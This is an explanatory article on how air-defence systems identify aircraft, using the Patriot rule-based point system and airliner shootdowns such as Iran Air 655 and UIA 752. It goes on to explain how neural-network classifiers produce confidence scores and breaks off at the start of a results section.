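# Neural networks in air defence: misidentified aircraft, unexplained errors and the delegation of firing authority

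## From radar contact to missile launch

Air defence protects people, territory and ships from attack from the air. A ground-based system consists of a radar, a control station with a small crew, and launchers loaded with guided missiles. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), at least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems. Aircraft are usually too far away for the crew to see directly, so they appear as symbols on a screen, and software does much of the work of identifying them. For decades engineers wrote that software as explicit rules. Developers are now adding neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to classify sensor data, and often they cannot explain why a network gave a particular wrong answer.

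The American Patriot system, which entered service in 1984, illustrates the whole path from radar contact to launch. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual later cleared for public release, describes the steps for crews of the time. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years with the system as an engineering psychologist. Neither source describes in detail the software that a battery runs today.

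A radar detects an object, and software builds a track, a record of the object's position, speed, height and heading over time. The system then classifies and identifies the track and ranks it against other threats. Someone with firing authority permits a shot, and a missile leaves the launcher. For a short time, the crew can still destroy the missile in flight. These steps overlap, since the software may revise a track's label every few seconds while the track is already being considered as a target.

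An imaginary airliner with 180 people on board takes off at night from an airport behind a ridge, forty kilometres from a battery whose crew expects an attack.

### Detection and tracking

The radar sends out pulses and measures the echoes, which give an object's direction and distance but don't identify it. Hillsides also produce echoes, so Patriot crews mapped the terrain beforehand and set the lowest angle at which the radar would search. The radar can't detect aircraft behind a hill. An airliner that takes off behind a ridge and clears it a minute or two later therefore appears on the screen suddenly, fairly near and climbing. A low-flying attacker would appear in much the same way, and the U.S. Army let its crews count such a "pop-up" as a sign of hostility.

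Once the battery has a stable track, it sends the track to the battalion's coordination centre, where a computer compares it with tracks from other batteries and from higher headquarters. If two tracks match, the battery receives whatever identity the other units have already given the object. This could save the airliner before anyone has looked at it, because a radar on the far side of the ridge may have followed it from the runway.

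The matching can also go wrong. If a crew has aligned its radar badly, it will report the airliner some distance from where neighbouring crews see it, and the computer may treat one aircraft as two. The computer may also merge two aircraft that fly close together into a single track, so that one is given the other's identity. Jamming can hide the distance and leave only a direction. The 1987 Patriot then needed bearings from at least three batteries to fix the position reliably. When the centre had more tracks than it could store, it dropped the least threatening ones, including friends, so a correctly labelled airliner was among the most likely to be dropped.

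### What the object is, and whose it is

Classification means deciding what kind of object a track is, such as an airliner, a fighter, a drone or a missile. Identification means deciding whether it is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. A crew can be certain that a track is a fighter without knowing which side is flying it.

The best single piece of evidence for identifying an aircraft is a valid answer to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The 1987 Patriot used an encrypted form called Mode 4, which Mode 5 has since replaced. A valid reply immediately made the track a "true friend", whatever label the software or an operator had given it. An enemy would need the secret key to produce that reply. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly fighter with a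 faulty transponder or an expired code doesn't reply, and neither do ordinary airliners, which don't carry the military equipment.

The airliner does have a civil transponder, which answers air traffic control with a four-digit code and, normally, its height. Military equipment can read the same code, which the military calls Mode 3. Most airliners also broadcast their identity and satellite-derived position unprompted. None of this is encrypted, so an attacker could imitate it, and a frightened crew has some reason to discount it. In the 1987 Patriot, a civil reply did not necessarily clear a track. If the computer had already labelled the track hostile or unknown, an officer might have to overrule it and enter "friend" by hand. The manual's list of identities (true friend, special friend, friend, assumed friend, unknown, hostile) has no separate entry for a civil aircraft.

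The remaining evidence is circumstantial.

| Evidence | What it contributes | How it can be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flight plan | Which civil flight should be where, and when | The flight leaves late or changes route; the battery has no link to air traffic control |
| Air corridor | An aircraft in an agreed lane is probably harmless | Weather pushes the pilot out of the lane; pilot and battery hold different versions of the map |
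| Speed and height | These rule out some classes, since no airliner in service flies at twice the speed of sound | Airliners, transports and slow-flying fighters overlap; the radar misjudges the height |
| Emissions | Jamming, or the signal of a known military radar, suggests a military aircraft | A silent aircraft gives no evidence; the receiver links a signal to the wrong track |
| Visual sighting | A pilot or a camera can make out shape and markings | Night, cloud or distance; no fighter is close enough to look |
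| Data from other units | A second view of the object and the history of its label | Jamming cuts the link; one unit's mistake spreads to the others |

The safety of civil aircraft depends heavily on corridors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the American doctrine for countering air and missile threats, separates positive control, in which controllers identify, track and direct aircraft electronically, from procedural control, which relies on designated airspace and published instructions. Commanders often change those instructions during intense operations, which is also when a battery or a pilot is most likely to be working from an outdated copy.

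The airliner has a working transponder and a valid flight plan, but it left forty minutes late and its pilot is now turning to avoid a thunderstorm.

### Written rules and learned software

Patriot's automatic identification mode used a points system to combine this kind of evidence. Every few seconds the computer compared a track's location, speed, IFF replies and jamming with criteria entered beforehand, adding points for friendly signs and subtracting them for hostile ones. The total determined the label. Crews could choose among three sets of point values, for peacetime, raised alert and war. The U.S. Army preferred this mode to manual labelling because it judged the software quicker and more consistent than its operators.

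The real values were in a classified companion volume, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a total of +4 or more makes a track an assumed friend, and −4 or less makes it hostile. The airliner starts with +3 for flying in its corridor and +2 for its moderate speed, so its total is 5 and it is labelled an assumed friend. When it turns away from the storm, it loses the 3 points for the corridor and enters a restricted zone, which subtracts 4. The total is now 2 − 4 = −2, and the label changes to unknown. If the crew had switched to wartime values, under which the zone subtracts 7, the same flight path would give 2 − 7 = −5 and the airliner would be labelled hostile.

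This is rule-based automation, software that follows criteria written by engineers. The label is wrong, and anyone with the log can trace the error within a minute to the 7 points assigned for the restricted zone.

A neural-network classifier instead learns from thousands of recorded tracks, each labelled with the correct answer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Given the turning airliner's track, it might return 0.91 for "fighter" and 0.07 for "airliner". Nobody wrote a rule about corridors or restricted zones. The developers can print every number inside the network, but no single number corresponds to "it entered the restricted zone, minus 7".

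ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, made this contrast central to an April 2026 report. ARI says Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system run on IF-THEN instructions that engineers can trace after an accident, whereas machine-learning systems acquire their decision rules in training. The contrast is sound. The difficulty with neural networks is that their developers cannot give a reason for an output that a person could check. ARI misplaces this difficulty when it calls the networks "not deterministic", because a trained network with fixed settings will ordinarily give the same output for the same input.

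Rules are not safer merely because people can read them. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and he left those to human operators, "if they have the time and expertise". A late airliner avoiding a storm near a war is one such situation. A well-trained network might handle it better than the point system did. That would have to be measured, because being able to trace an error afterwards does not show which system performs better.

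### The decision to fire

Once tracks are labelled, the system ranks them by threat, generally weighing how dangerous each one is and how soon it could reach something worth defending. Patriot's computer placed the most threatening eligible tracks in a "to-be-engaged queue" on the operators' screens. Once the airliner's label has put it in that queue, it is a proposed target.

Hawley describes the steps from radar contact to launch as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the first stage the radar detects and classifies the object, and people add outside information and context. They then ask whether it is hostile and whether the rules of engagement, the orders on when force is permissible, make it a valid target. The two operating modes differ at the third stage, deciding. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until a person authorises the shot, so it holds fire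 while an operator hesitates over the airliner. In automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it, so if the operator hesitates too long, it fires on the airliner.

A Patriot crew could set identification to automatic while keeping engagement semi-automatic. An officer still decided whether to fire, but perhaps on the basis of a label that no person had produced or examined. For this reason, Bode and Watts want operators to know their system's weaknesses, including classification errors, and to be able to question its targeting decisions.

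The 1987 crew had a built-in check. One operator started and monitored engagements, while another, at a second console, had to make sure no friendly aircraft came under fire. If the second operator noticed the civil code, or called headquarters and learned of a delayed departure, the crew would not shoot down the airliner.

According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement, and its designers adapted it from Safeguard, an anti-missile system for nuclear war. Units were at first told not to use the mode. Incoming ballistic missiles later made it hard to avoid, because those engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to direct each step. The Army's trust in the mode grew before two friendly-fire shoot-downs in 2003.

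Engagement authority is the right to order or permit a shot at a track, as distinct from the ability to fire. In American practice, it starts well above the battery. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the joint force commander typically delegates it to the commander responsible for air defence across the area. It may stay at that level when there is no active conflict, or pass down to regional or sector commanders during a war or just before one. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* says that when identification is difficult, the lowest tactical level to hold this authority may be the control and reporting centre, a radar and control unit that manages one sector. The same doctrine urges "great caution" with autonomous combat identification because of the risk of friendly fire.

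Self-defence is the usual exception. Doctrine that the U.S. Air Force issued in 2025 treats the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement, but practice has at times been stricter. Hawley recounts that after the second shoot-down of 2003 the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence, and in 2017 he reported that it still held engagement authority for any Patriot launch. Having to ask a distant commander gives the airliner another chance of being correctly identified, provided there is time to ask and the headquarters has better information than the battery. If the headquarters sees the same wrong label over the same data link, its approval adds very little protection.

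### Launch and abort

After the firing order, the control station loads guidance data into the missile and starts its countdown. In the 1987 system, the radar tracked both missile and target after launch, and the ground computer steered the missile until it hit the target or came close enough to explode. The crew could still abort, which was the last chance for anyone on the ground to save a misidentified airliner. One method in the manual was to switch off the radar's transmissions. This destroyed any missile in flight, but the battery also lost all its tracks and its ability to interrogate aircraft. A crew that believes an attack is under way will be reluctant to do this. To abort, someone also has to learn something new in the seconds that remain, such as a radio call from air traffic control or a transponder code that nobody had looked at.

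### A wrong label, a wrong shot and an unexplained error

Three things can fail here, and each needs a different remedy. One is the label, when the system or the crew mistakes the airliner for a fighter or for an enemy aircraft. A wrong label harms nobody if someone checks it and holds fire.

A wrong decision to fire often follows from a mislabelled track, but even a perfect classifier would not prevent every such decision. A crew might shoot at a track that it correctly regards as unknown, or an officer might misunderstand which mode the battery is in.

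An error is unexplained if the inquiry afterwards cannot find its cause, whether or not the aircraft was shot down. Under the point system, the airliner could be shot down because of an error that investigators fully explain by the next morning. If a neural network scored the airliner as a fighter, an officer could still save it by ringing the airport in time, but the developers might never find out why the network gave it that score. They could not then be sure which other late departures would get the same score.

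## Airliners fired on by mistake

Air-defence crews fired on airliners by mistake long before their equipment used neural networks, and they have also mistakenly fired on their own side's aircraft. Five cases involving civil aircraft, from 1988 to 2026, provide a baseline for judging newer systems. No investigator or official is known to have reported that a neural network labelled the target in any of them.

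### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that the U.S. Navy had seldom used in battle. In the report of the American military inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Fogarty (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes on which Aegis had recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own assessments. Fogarty, Crist and Crowe disagreed about which mistakes mattered.

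The airliner took off at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. It was 27 minutes late for a short flight to Dubai, and it climbed towards 14,000 feet (about 4,300 metres) inside a corridor 37 kilometres wide. Its transponder transmitted the civil code 6760 throughout. When it took off, Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. In the previous month American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners.

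Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds from the first radar detection, at 87 kilometres, to the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, had less time because he was directing the gun battle. He learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before his decision according to Crist, or three minutes and 40 seconds according to Fogarty. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was within about 19 kilometres.

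#### The transponder reply

An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14. He had seen a reply in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Another sailor then tagged the track "F-14" on one of the ship's large screens.

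The reply almost certainly came from a different aircraft. The supervisor's control unit accepted transponder replies from one selected area at a time. When he selected the airliner's track, the unit set that area around Bandar Abbas, but the area did not move with the track. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew towards the ship, so the unit was still accepting replies from the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. Its signal would not normally have reached the ship, but that morning's weather had produced a duct, a layer of air that carries radio waves beyond their usual range. The main Aegis computer, which matched replies to tracks, recorded only the airliner's civil code.

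The supervisor had also looked at the list of civil flights and missed this one, probably because of the delay and some confusion over time zones. One officer saw the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it was possibly a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers also held fire when the aircraft was 37 kilometres away, the distance at which he had told his superior he intended to shoot.

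By then the crew of Vincennes saw the aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile. Vincennes and a nearby frigate, USS Sides, made eleven radio challenges, seven of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. On the civil distress frequency, Vincennes gave the aircraft's speed over the ground, which was about 50 knots higher than the airspeed on the pilots' instruments. Only the single challenge from Sides included the aircraft's transponder code, which could have shown the pilots that the challenge was meant for them. Fogarty judged the warnings ambiguous and thought that the pilots, busy with the climb, were probably not listening to the distress frequency. Investigators from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, found the pilots properly certificated and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly, according to *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding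 Investigation* (1989).

#### The height

Rogers received correct reports of the aircraft's height until it was about 28 kilometres away. A petty officer then began reporting over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, as an attacker might, but it never descended before the missiles hit it. One controller later remembered a height of 7,700 feet at 28 kilometres, when Aegis had recorded 11,000. At 19 kilometres Aegis had recorded 12,950 feet, but another controller remembered 7,800 and told the inquiry that he could not get the figure out of his mind.

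The correct height was available on a small numerical readout at each console, including one directly in front of the officer advising Rogers on air threats. That officer passed on the report of a descent without checking the readout. The four large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show height. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

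Crowe called the petty officer's report of a descent the most puzzling error of all, and no one could establish why he made it. Fogarty suggested that he might have read out only the distance, which was falling, and that listeners took the numbers for altitudes. He might also have mixed up distance and altitude on his readout. Two Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced he was facing an F-14 and unconsciously made the data fit an attack.

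A change of track number may also have confused the crew. According to the timeline, the ship first reported the airliner as track 4474 and then changed its number to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, one operator called up 4474 for five seconds, but by then that number belonged to another aircraft, 200 kilometres away and flying at 448 knots. Several of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 445 or 450 knots, although its recorded speed was about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships, but did not connect the speed the crew remembered with that of the other aircraft. The match may be a coincidence, and it would not by itself explain a report that the airliner was descending.

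The inquiry could explain one of the false memories. A supervisor remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the airliner had reached as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Meanwhile, the crew's version had become the official one. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had first told the public the aircraft was diving, flying at over 500 miles per hour and outside its corridor. All three statements were wrong. Without the tapes, investigators would have had far less evidence to challenge them.

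#### What Iran disputes

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In its written case, the Islamic Republic of Iran (1990) denied that the shooting was an accident and called it an international crime. One part is headed "IR 655 Was Not Misidentified by the U.S. Warships", and another calls the American explanation the "F-14 Theory". Iran pointed out that Vincennes had the civil timetable on board and that Flight 655 was the only flight due to cross the Gulf from Bandar Abbas so early that day. It also stressed that the ship was inside Iranian territorial waters when it fired.

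Iran also complained that ICAO's own investigation relied heavily on the American report, which Washington had released with hundreds of deletions and which ICAO's investigators could not fully check. ICAO's governing Council nevertheless attributed the "accidental destruction" of the airliner to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft" in a resolution of March 1989, which is included in ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). The court never ruled on the facts, because the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families without admitting liability.

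The United States and Iran agree that the airliner was climbing, inside its corridor and transmitting a civil code. They disagree about what the crew of the Vincennes believed and whether any mistake excuses the shooting. Before firing, the crew told their superiors that an F-14 was approaching and broadcast a warning addressed to an "Iranian F-14". This is hard to reconcile with the crew knowing that they were shooting at an airliner, but it does not resolve Iran's complaints about the ship's position or the crew's failure to recognise a scheduled flight.

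### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020 a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Iran had not closed the airspace to civil flights, and the airliner had taken off nearly an hour late.

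The weapon was a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar, operators and missiles on one vehicle. According to the final report that Iran's accident investigators published in March 2021, the crew had failed to realign the vehicle properly with north after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the launcher and flying north-west, away from the airport, but on the operator's screen it appeared in the south-west, flying north-east towards Tehran.

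The operator reported the target over the communications network, but his message never reached the command centre. Under Iran's procedures he should not have fired without an answer. He fired anyway, less than three minutes after the airliner took off and less than a minute after he detected it. He launched a second missile about half a minute later. A Revolutionary Guards commander said soon after the shooting that the operator mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

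The 100-degree misalignment explains the false direction, but it didn't affect the target's distance, height or speed, so the target should still have appeared to be climbing. A cruise missile attacking Tehran would more likely have stayed low. The operator also didn't need to rely on his bearings alone, since anyone in the chain of command could have called air traffic control and confirmed that an airliner had just departed.

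Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, set up its own forensic team. In June 2021 the team reported that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack and that the operator had probably decided on his own to fire. It held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for allowing such a situation to arise, and criticised Iran for leaving important questions unanswered. Iran's explanation of the misalignment is specific and mechanically plausible, but Iran controlled the launcher, the witnesses and the military records, so outsiders have not been able to test it as Fogarty could test the Vincennes crew's memories.

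### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, in fog. Ukrainian drones had attacked the city repeatedly that autumn and winter. About 40 minutes after take-off the pilots had reported losing satellite navigation, and the aircraft had stopped broadcasting its position, most likely because of jamming. Eighty-one minutes after take-off, an explosion sent fragments through the fuselage. The pilots, who thought they had hit birds, lost their hydraulic controls but kept the aircraft in the air for another 74 minutes and crossed the Caspian Sea. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

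Reuters reported in February 2025 that investigators had recovered part of a missile from the fuselage. It came from a Pantsir-S, a Russian system that carries guns and missiles. President Vladimir Putin first apologised for a "tragic incident" without accepting that Russian forces had hit the aircraft. In October 2025 he acknowledged that a Russian missile had exploded several metres from it, and mentioned Ukrainian drones and technical faults in the air-defence system. On 15 April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation. They attributed the crash to an unintentional strike by air defences in Russian airspace.

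These findings explain why the aircraft crashed but almost nothing about the decision to fire. The public record does not establish what label the airliner had on the crew's screen, how long the crew had been following it, or whether the system was in an automatic mode. "Technical faults" could mean a bad radar track, a broken data link or a missile that missed its intended target and exploded near the airliner. Jamming may have contributed. Russian forces jam satellite navigation to counter drones, which also deprives airliners of the position they normally broadcast, but no one has shown that the Pantsir crew was relying on that broadcast.

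### Shots at supposed drones

Small drones have given soldiers a new reason to fire at unidentified objects in the sky. On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers guarding Ukrainian pilots at the Borris military range opened fire on what they took for a drone. Flight-tracking data showed a passenger aircraft nearby at 2,800 metres. The military at first said the soldiers had fired about ten minutes after it passed, at an object 150 to 200 metres above the range. After Danish media found witnesses who remembered earlier shots, the defence minister ordered the military to redo its report. According to an AFP account carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, the revised report put the shots earlier and did not rule out that the soldiers had fired as the airliner passed.

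That does not establish that the soldiers aimed at the airliner, and they still maintain that they saw a drone. A person on the ground cannot reliably judge an object's height without knowing its size. An airliner with a 36-metre wingspan at 2,800 metres looks as wide as an object a little over two metres across at 175 metres (36 × 175 ÷ 2,800 = 2.25), so at a glance a large distant aircraft can be mistaken for a small one nearby. The soldiers could have told the two apart with a radar track or a check of civil flight data, but it is unclear how much of either they had.

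On the evening of 28 May 2026, Israeli troops near Beit El, a settlement in the occupied West Bank, fired at a civilian aircraft on its way to Ben Gurion Airport. The military acknowledged the next day that they had mistaken it for a drone. Arnaout (2026), citing The Times of Israel, reported that the military had sent the soldiers to search for several unidentified drones after residents raised the alarm. Controllers had moved the approach routes eastwards, so aircraft were passing over Beit El at relatively low heights. The military was also examining whether a police drone had caused the residents' reports. No injuries or damage were reported, and the military did not specify what weapons the soldiers used.

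| Case | Wrong information | Time to decide | Part played by automation | Cause traced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | A military reply linked to the wrong aircraft; a climb reported as a descent | About 7 minutes from detection; roughly 4 for the captain | Tracked the aircraft and recorded its height and code correctly; people chose the label and fired | Transponder error largely; height error not |
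| Ukraine International 752 | Direction of flight | Under a minute from detection | Displayed bearings from a misaligned launcher; the operator fired | Largely, if Iran's account is right |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Not public | Not public | Not public | The missile strike, but not the reason for it |
| Borris | Unclear; possibly the object's height and size | Not public | None reported | No; the military has revised the time of the shots |
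| Beit El | Airliner or other civil aircraft taken for a drone | Not public | None reported | Suspected factors only |

### Whether a machine would have done better

People have drawn two opposite lessons from Iran Air 655. The first is that the crew made the mistake even though the machine was right. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, until leaks from the inquiry blamed its operators. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer.

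The computer had the height and the transponder code right while several trained people had them wrong, and an automatic warning that the aircraft was climbing, not descending, would have taken the crew almost no time to read. It is much less clear whether the warning would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because an aircraft climbing through 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship and an enemy could have used a civil code as a disguise. Rogers testified that height was one piece of information among many. Even with every measurement corrected, he would still have faced an unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield, flying towards him during a battle and not answering the radio.

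Aegis could not have resolved that doubt because it did not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe stressed when defending it. To save the airliner, a system would have had to recognise a civil flight from its climb, its code and its position in the corridor, and give those signs more weight than the crew's fear of a disguised attack. The case shows that computers can report measurements more reliably than frightened people, but not whether they can make that judgement.

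The actions of USS Sides's crew show that the aircraft could be judged correctly with the equipment of the time. Some of the crew took it for a regular civil flight, and the captain decided it was no threat. He considered how close it would pass to his ship, what an F-14 could do to a ship, the lack of fighter radar signals and what earlier flights had done. But the aircraft was not heading for Sides, and Sides was not fighting gunboats, so a mistake would have put his ship at little risk.

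The second lesson is that people misread, or trusted too much, a machine that they did not fully understand. The misreading is well documented. The supervisor was looking at a genuine reply from the wrong place, and the control unit gave little indication of this. Fogarty recommended that the listening area follow the selected track and that the large screens be able to show height. Crowe wanted further work on the displays. Both officers also maintained that Aegis had worked as designed, which is true but has little relevance, since they were recommending changes to the design.

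There is less evidence of excessive trust in the system. The commander who approved the engagement from another ship had no usable live data link to check what Vincennes told him, and he agreed partly because he had confidence in Aegis. But the officer advising Rogers on board Vincennes testified that the data on his display had meant little to him because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, may describe the transponder error. It cannot explain the height error, because the system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing.

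The shooting in Tehran complicates the case for trusting the machine. If the Iranian account is correct, the operator believed a screen that showed the wrong position and heading for the aircraft, and a fully automatic launcher with the same misalignment would have used the same false bearings. The screen may well have shown the correct height, but to use it, someone would have had to notice that a supposed cruise missile was climbing, or an engineer would have had to write a rule that checked for this.

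## How a neural network labels an aircraft

In late September 2026 the Dutch software company Intelic tested an air-defence system at a disused airbase by the North Sea. Its program, Nexus, combined data from other companies' radars, sensors and cameras and identified an incoming object as an enemy attack. Image-recognition software then used a reconnaissance drone's pictures to confirm that the object was an enemy drone. A person approved the launch, and an interceptor drone intercepted the mock target.

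Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026) also quoted Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, who claimed the process could be fully autonomous. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua gave the same account but credited Reuters, so its report is not independent confirmation. Although a successful interception is good evidence that the parts work together, it is poor evidence of how often the software would mistake a harmless aircraft for an enemy drone. Measuring that error rate would require many trials, including some with light aircraft, friendly drones and birds.

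Neither account describes the design of Intelic's software, but nearly all current image recognition uses neural networks, which all turn sensor data into a label in much the same way.

### What the network receives

A neural network takes numbers as input, and the easiest to obtain are those already in the track. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) used an aircraft's velocity and acceleration in three directions, its height, its rate of turn and the strength of its radar echo. Patriot's point system used some of the same data.

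A radar that transmits a wide band of frequencies can also divide the echo into thin slices by distance, producing a range profile. Each slice is c/2B deep, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*, used a bandwidth of 320 megahertz, giving slices about 47 centimetres deep. An Airbus A320 is 37.6 metres long, so seen from the front it fills about 80 slices, with peaks where parts such as the engines and tail reflect strongly. The shorter A319 fills about eight fewer.

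According to *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026), long-range radars commonly reduce a target to a single line of numbers, called a range profile, because they scan large areas quickly and a full two-dimensional picture would take too much computing. But the profile changes with the viewing angle. *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (Bi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes profiles as highly sensitive even to small changes of angle, and the radar does not measure that angle directly. In tests on ships and ground vehicles, classifiers that received the angle, or an estimate of it, did better than those that did not.

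A radar image adds a second dimension. A satellite or aircraft makes one by combining echoes from many points along its path, while a fixed radar uses the target's rotation. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite images of airliners at Chinese airports, with a resolution of about one metre.

An aircraft's moving parts add their own pattern to its radar echo. An object's motion towards or away from a radar shifts the frequency of the echo, which is called the Doppler effect. If a drone approaches at 15 metres a second and the radar transmits at 10 gigahertz, the drone's body shifts the echo by about 1,000 hertz. Rotor tips moving at 100 metres a second spread part of the echo by up to 6,700 hertz on either side of that, repeatedly as the blades turn. A bird's wings beat far more slowly than a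 rotor turns. This difference helps tell small drones from birds, which reflect radar about equally strongly, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). The spinning blades of a jet engine can produce a comparable pattern when the radar beam enters the intake.

Camera images are the easiest input for a person to check, but they require a clear view and a short distance. At 10 kilometres, a camera with a 10-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across covers a width of about 1,750 metres. An airliner with a 36-metre wingspan would be about 40 pixels wide, and a two-metre drone would be about two pixels wide. One solution is to send a reconnaissance drone closer, as Intelic did. Bhutia and colleagues chose flight paths over images partly because other objects can hide the target in combat and because realistic training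 pictures are hard to produce.

### From numbers to a confidence score

The most accurate single classifier that Bhutia and colleagues tested was a small neural network. It classified one second of flight at a time, using 50 measurements of each of nine quantities. A program first condensed each set of 50 into 11 statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the spread, so the network received 9 × 11 = 99 numbers.

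These went into a layer of 99 units. Each unit multiplies every input by its own weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve that returns a value between 0 and 1:

$$h = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{99}x_{99} + b)$$

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and σ is the curve. The 99 results go into a second layer of the same kind, and a final layer turns its output into eight raw scores, one for each class. The network has one weight per connection and one constant per unit, for a total of 9,900 + 9,900 + 800 = 20,600 adjustable numbers, which is very few by current standards. Networks for range profiles and images are larger and usually begin with short filters that slide along the data, so they can detect a pattern, such as a pair of engine echoes, wherever it appears.

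A raw score can be any number, positive or negative. Most classifiers convert the raw scores into confidence scores with a formula called softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In this formula, z is the raw score for a class, p is the confidence score for the same class, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a network with three classes gives raw scores of 4 for missile, 1 for drone and 0 for fighter. The three exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by this total gives about 0.94 for missile, 0.05 for drone and 0.02 for fighter, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The operator's screen might then show "missile, 0.94".

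Softmax only compares the raw scores with one another, so an output of 0.94 for missile does not by itself mean a 94% chance that the object is a missile. If training had produced scores twice as large, 8, 2 and 0, the same object would get 0.997 for missile without any new evidence. To find out whether 0.94 means 94 correct answers in 100, someone has to collect many outputs near 0.94 and count how many were right.

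The confidence scores also have to add up to 1 across the classes the developers chose. If the late airliner from behind the ridge went through this three-class network, the network would still divide all its confidence among missile, drone and fighter. Developers can add a separate test that rejects unfamiliar objects. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) evaluated one in *JointHRRP-Net* for aircraft types missing from the training data.

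### Training on labelled examples

A new network starts with more or less random weights, so its first labels are useless. Training corrects the weights using examples whose correct class the developers already know. For each example, a program calculates a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct class a high confidence score. The standard loss is −ln(p), where p is that score and ln is the natural logarithm.

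The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence score for the correct class. In the example above, it is about 0.07 if the object really was a missile and about 4.07 if it was a fighter. With softmax, the rate at which the loss changes as a raw score rises is the confidence score minus 1 for the correct class, and the confidence score itself for the others. For the mislabelled fighter, these rates are 0.94 for missile, 0.05 for drone and −0.98 for fighter. To reduce the loss, the program therefore adjusts the weights in all the layers so that the missile score falls a good deal, the drone score falls slightly and the fighter score rises. It then repeats this for the other examples. Sun and colleagues went through their training set 50 times, and they added a second term to the loss that draws examples of the same aircraft type closer together inside the network.

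Developers measure a network's accuracy on labelled examples that they kept out of training. Bhutia and colleagues simulated 500 flights for each class, then used 70% of them for training, 10% for checks during development and 20% for the final test.

Training examples need correct labels, which are difficult to obtain for military aircraft. A researcher can record radar echoes near an airport and match them to the identities that airliners broadcast. Hostile fighters do not broadcast theirs, and armed forces keep most of their own recordings secret, so researchers often simulate military aircraft. Public collections of aircraft data are small even for radar images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists a 2022 set with 3,032 images of six aircraft types, whereas a recent set of ground vehicles has 194,324 images of 40 types.

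### Measured accuracy

The following results come from the researchers' own tests of their own methods.

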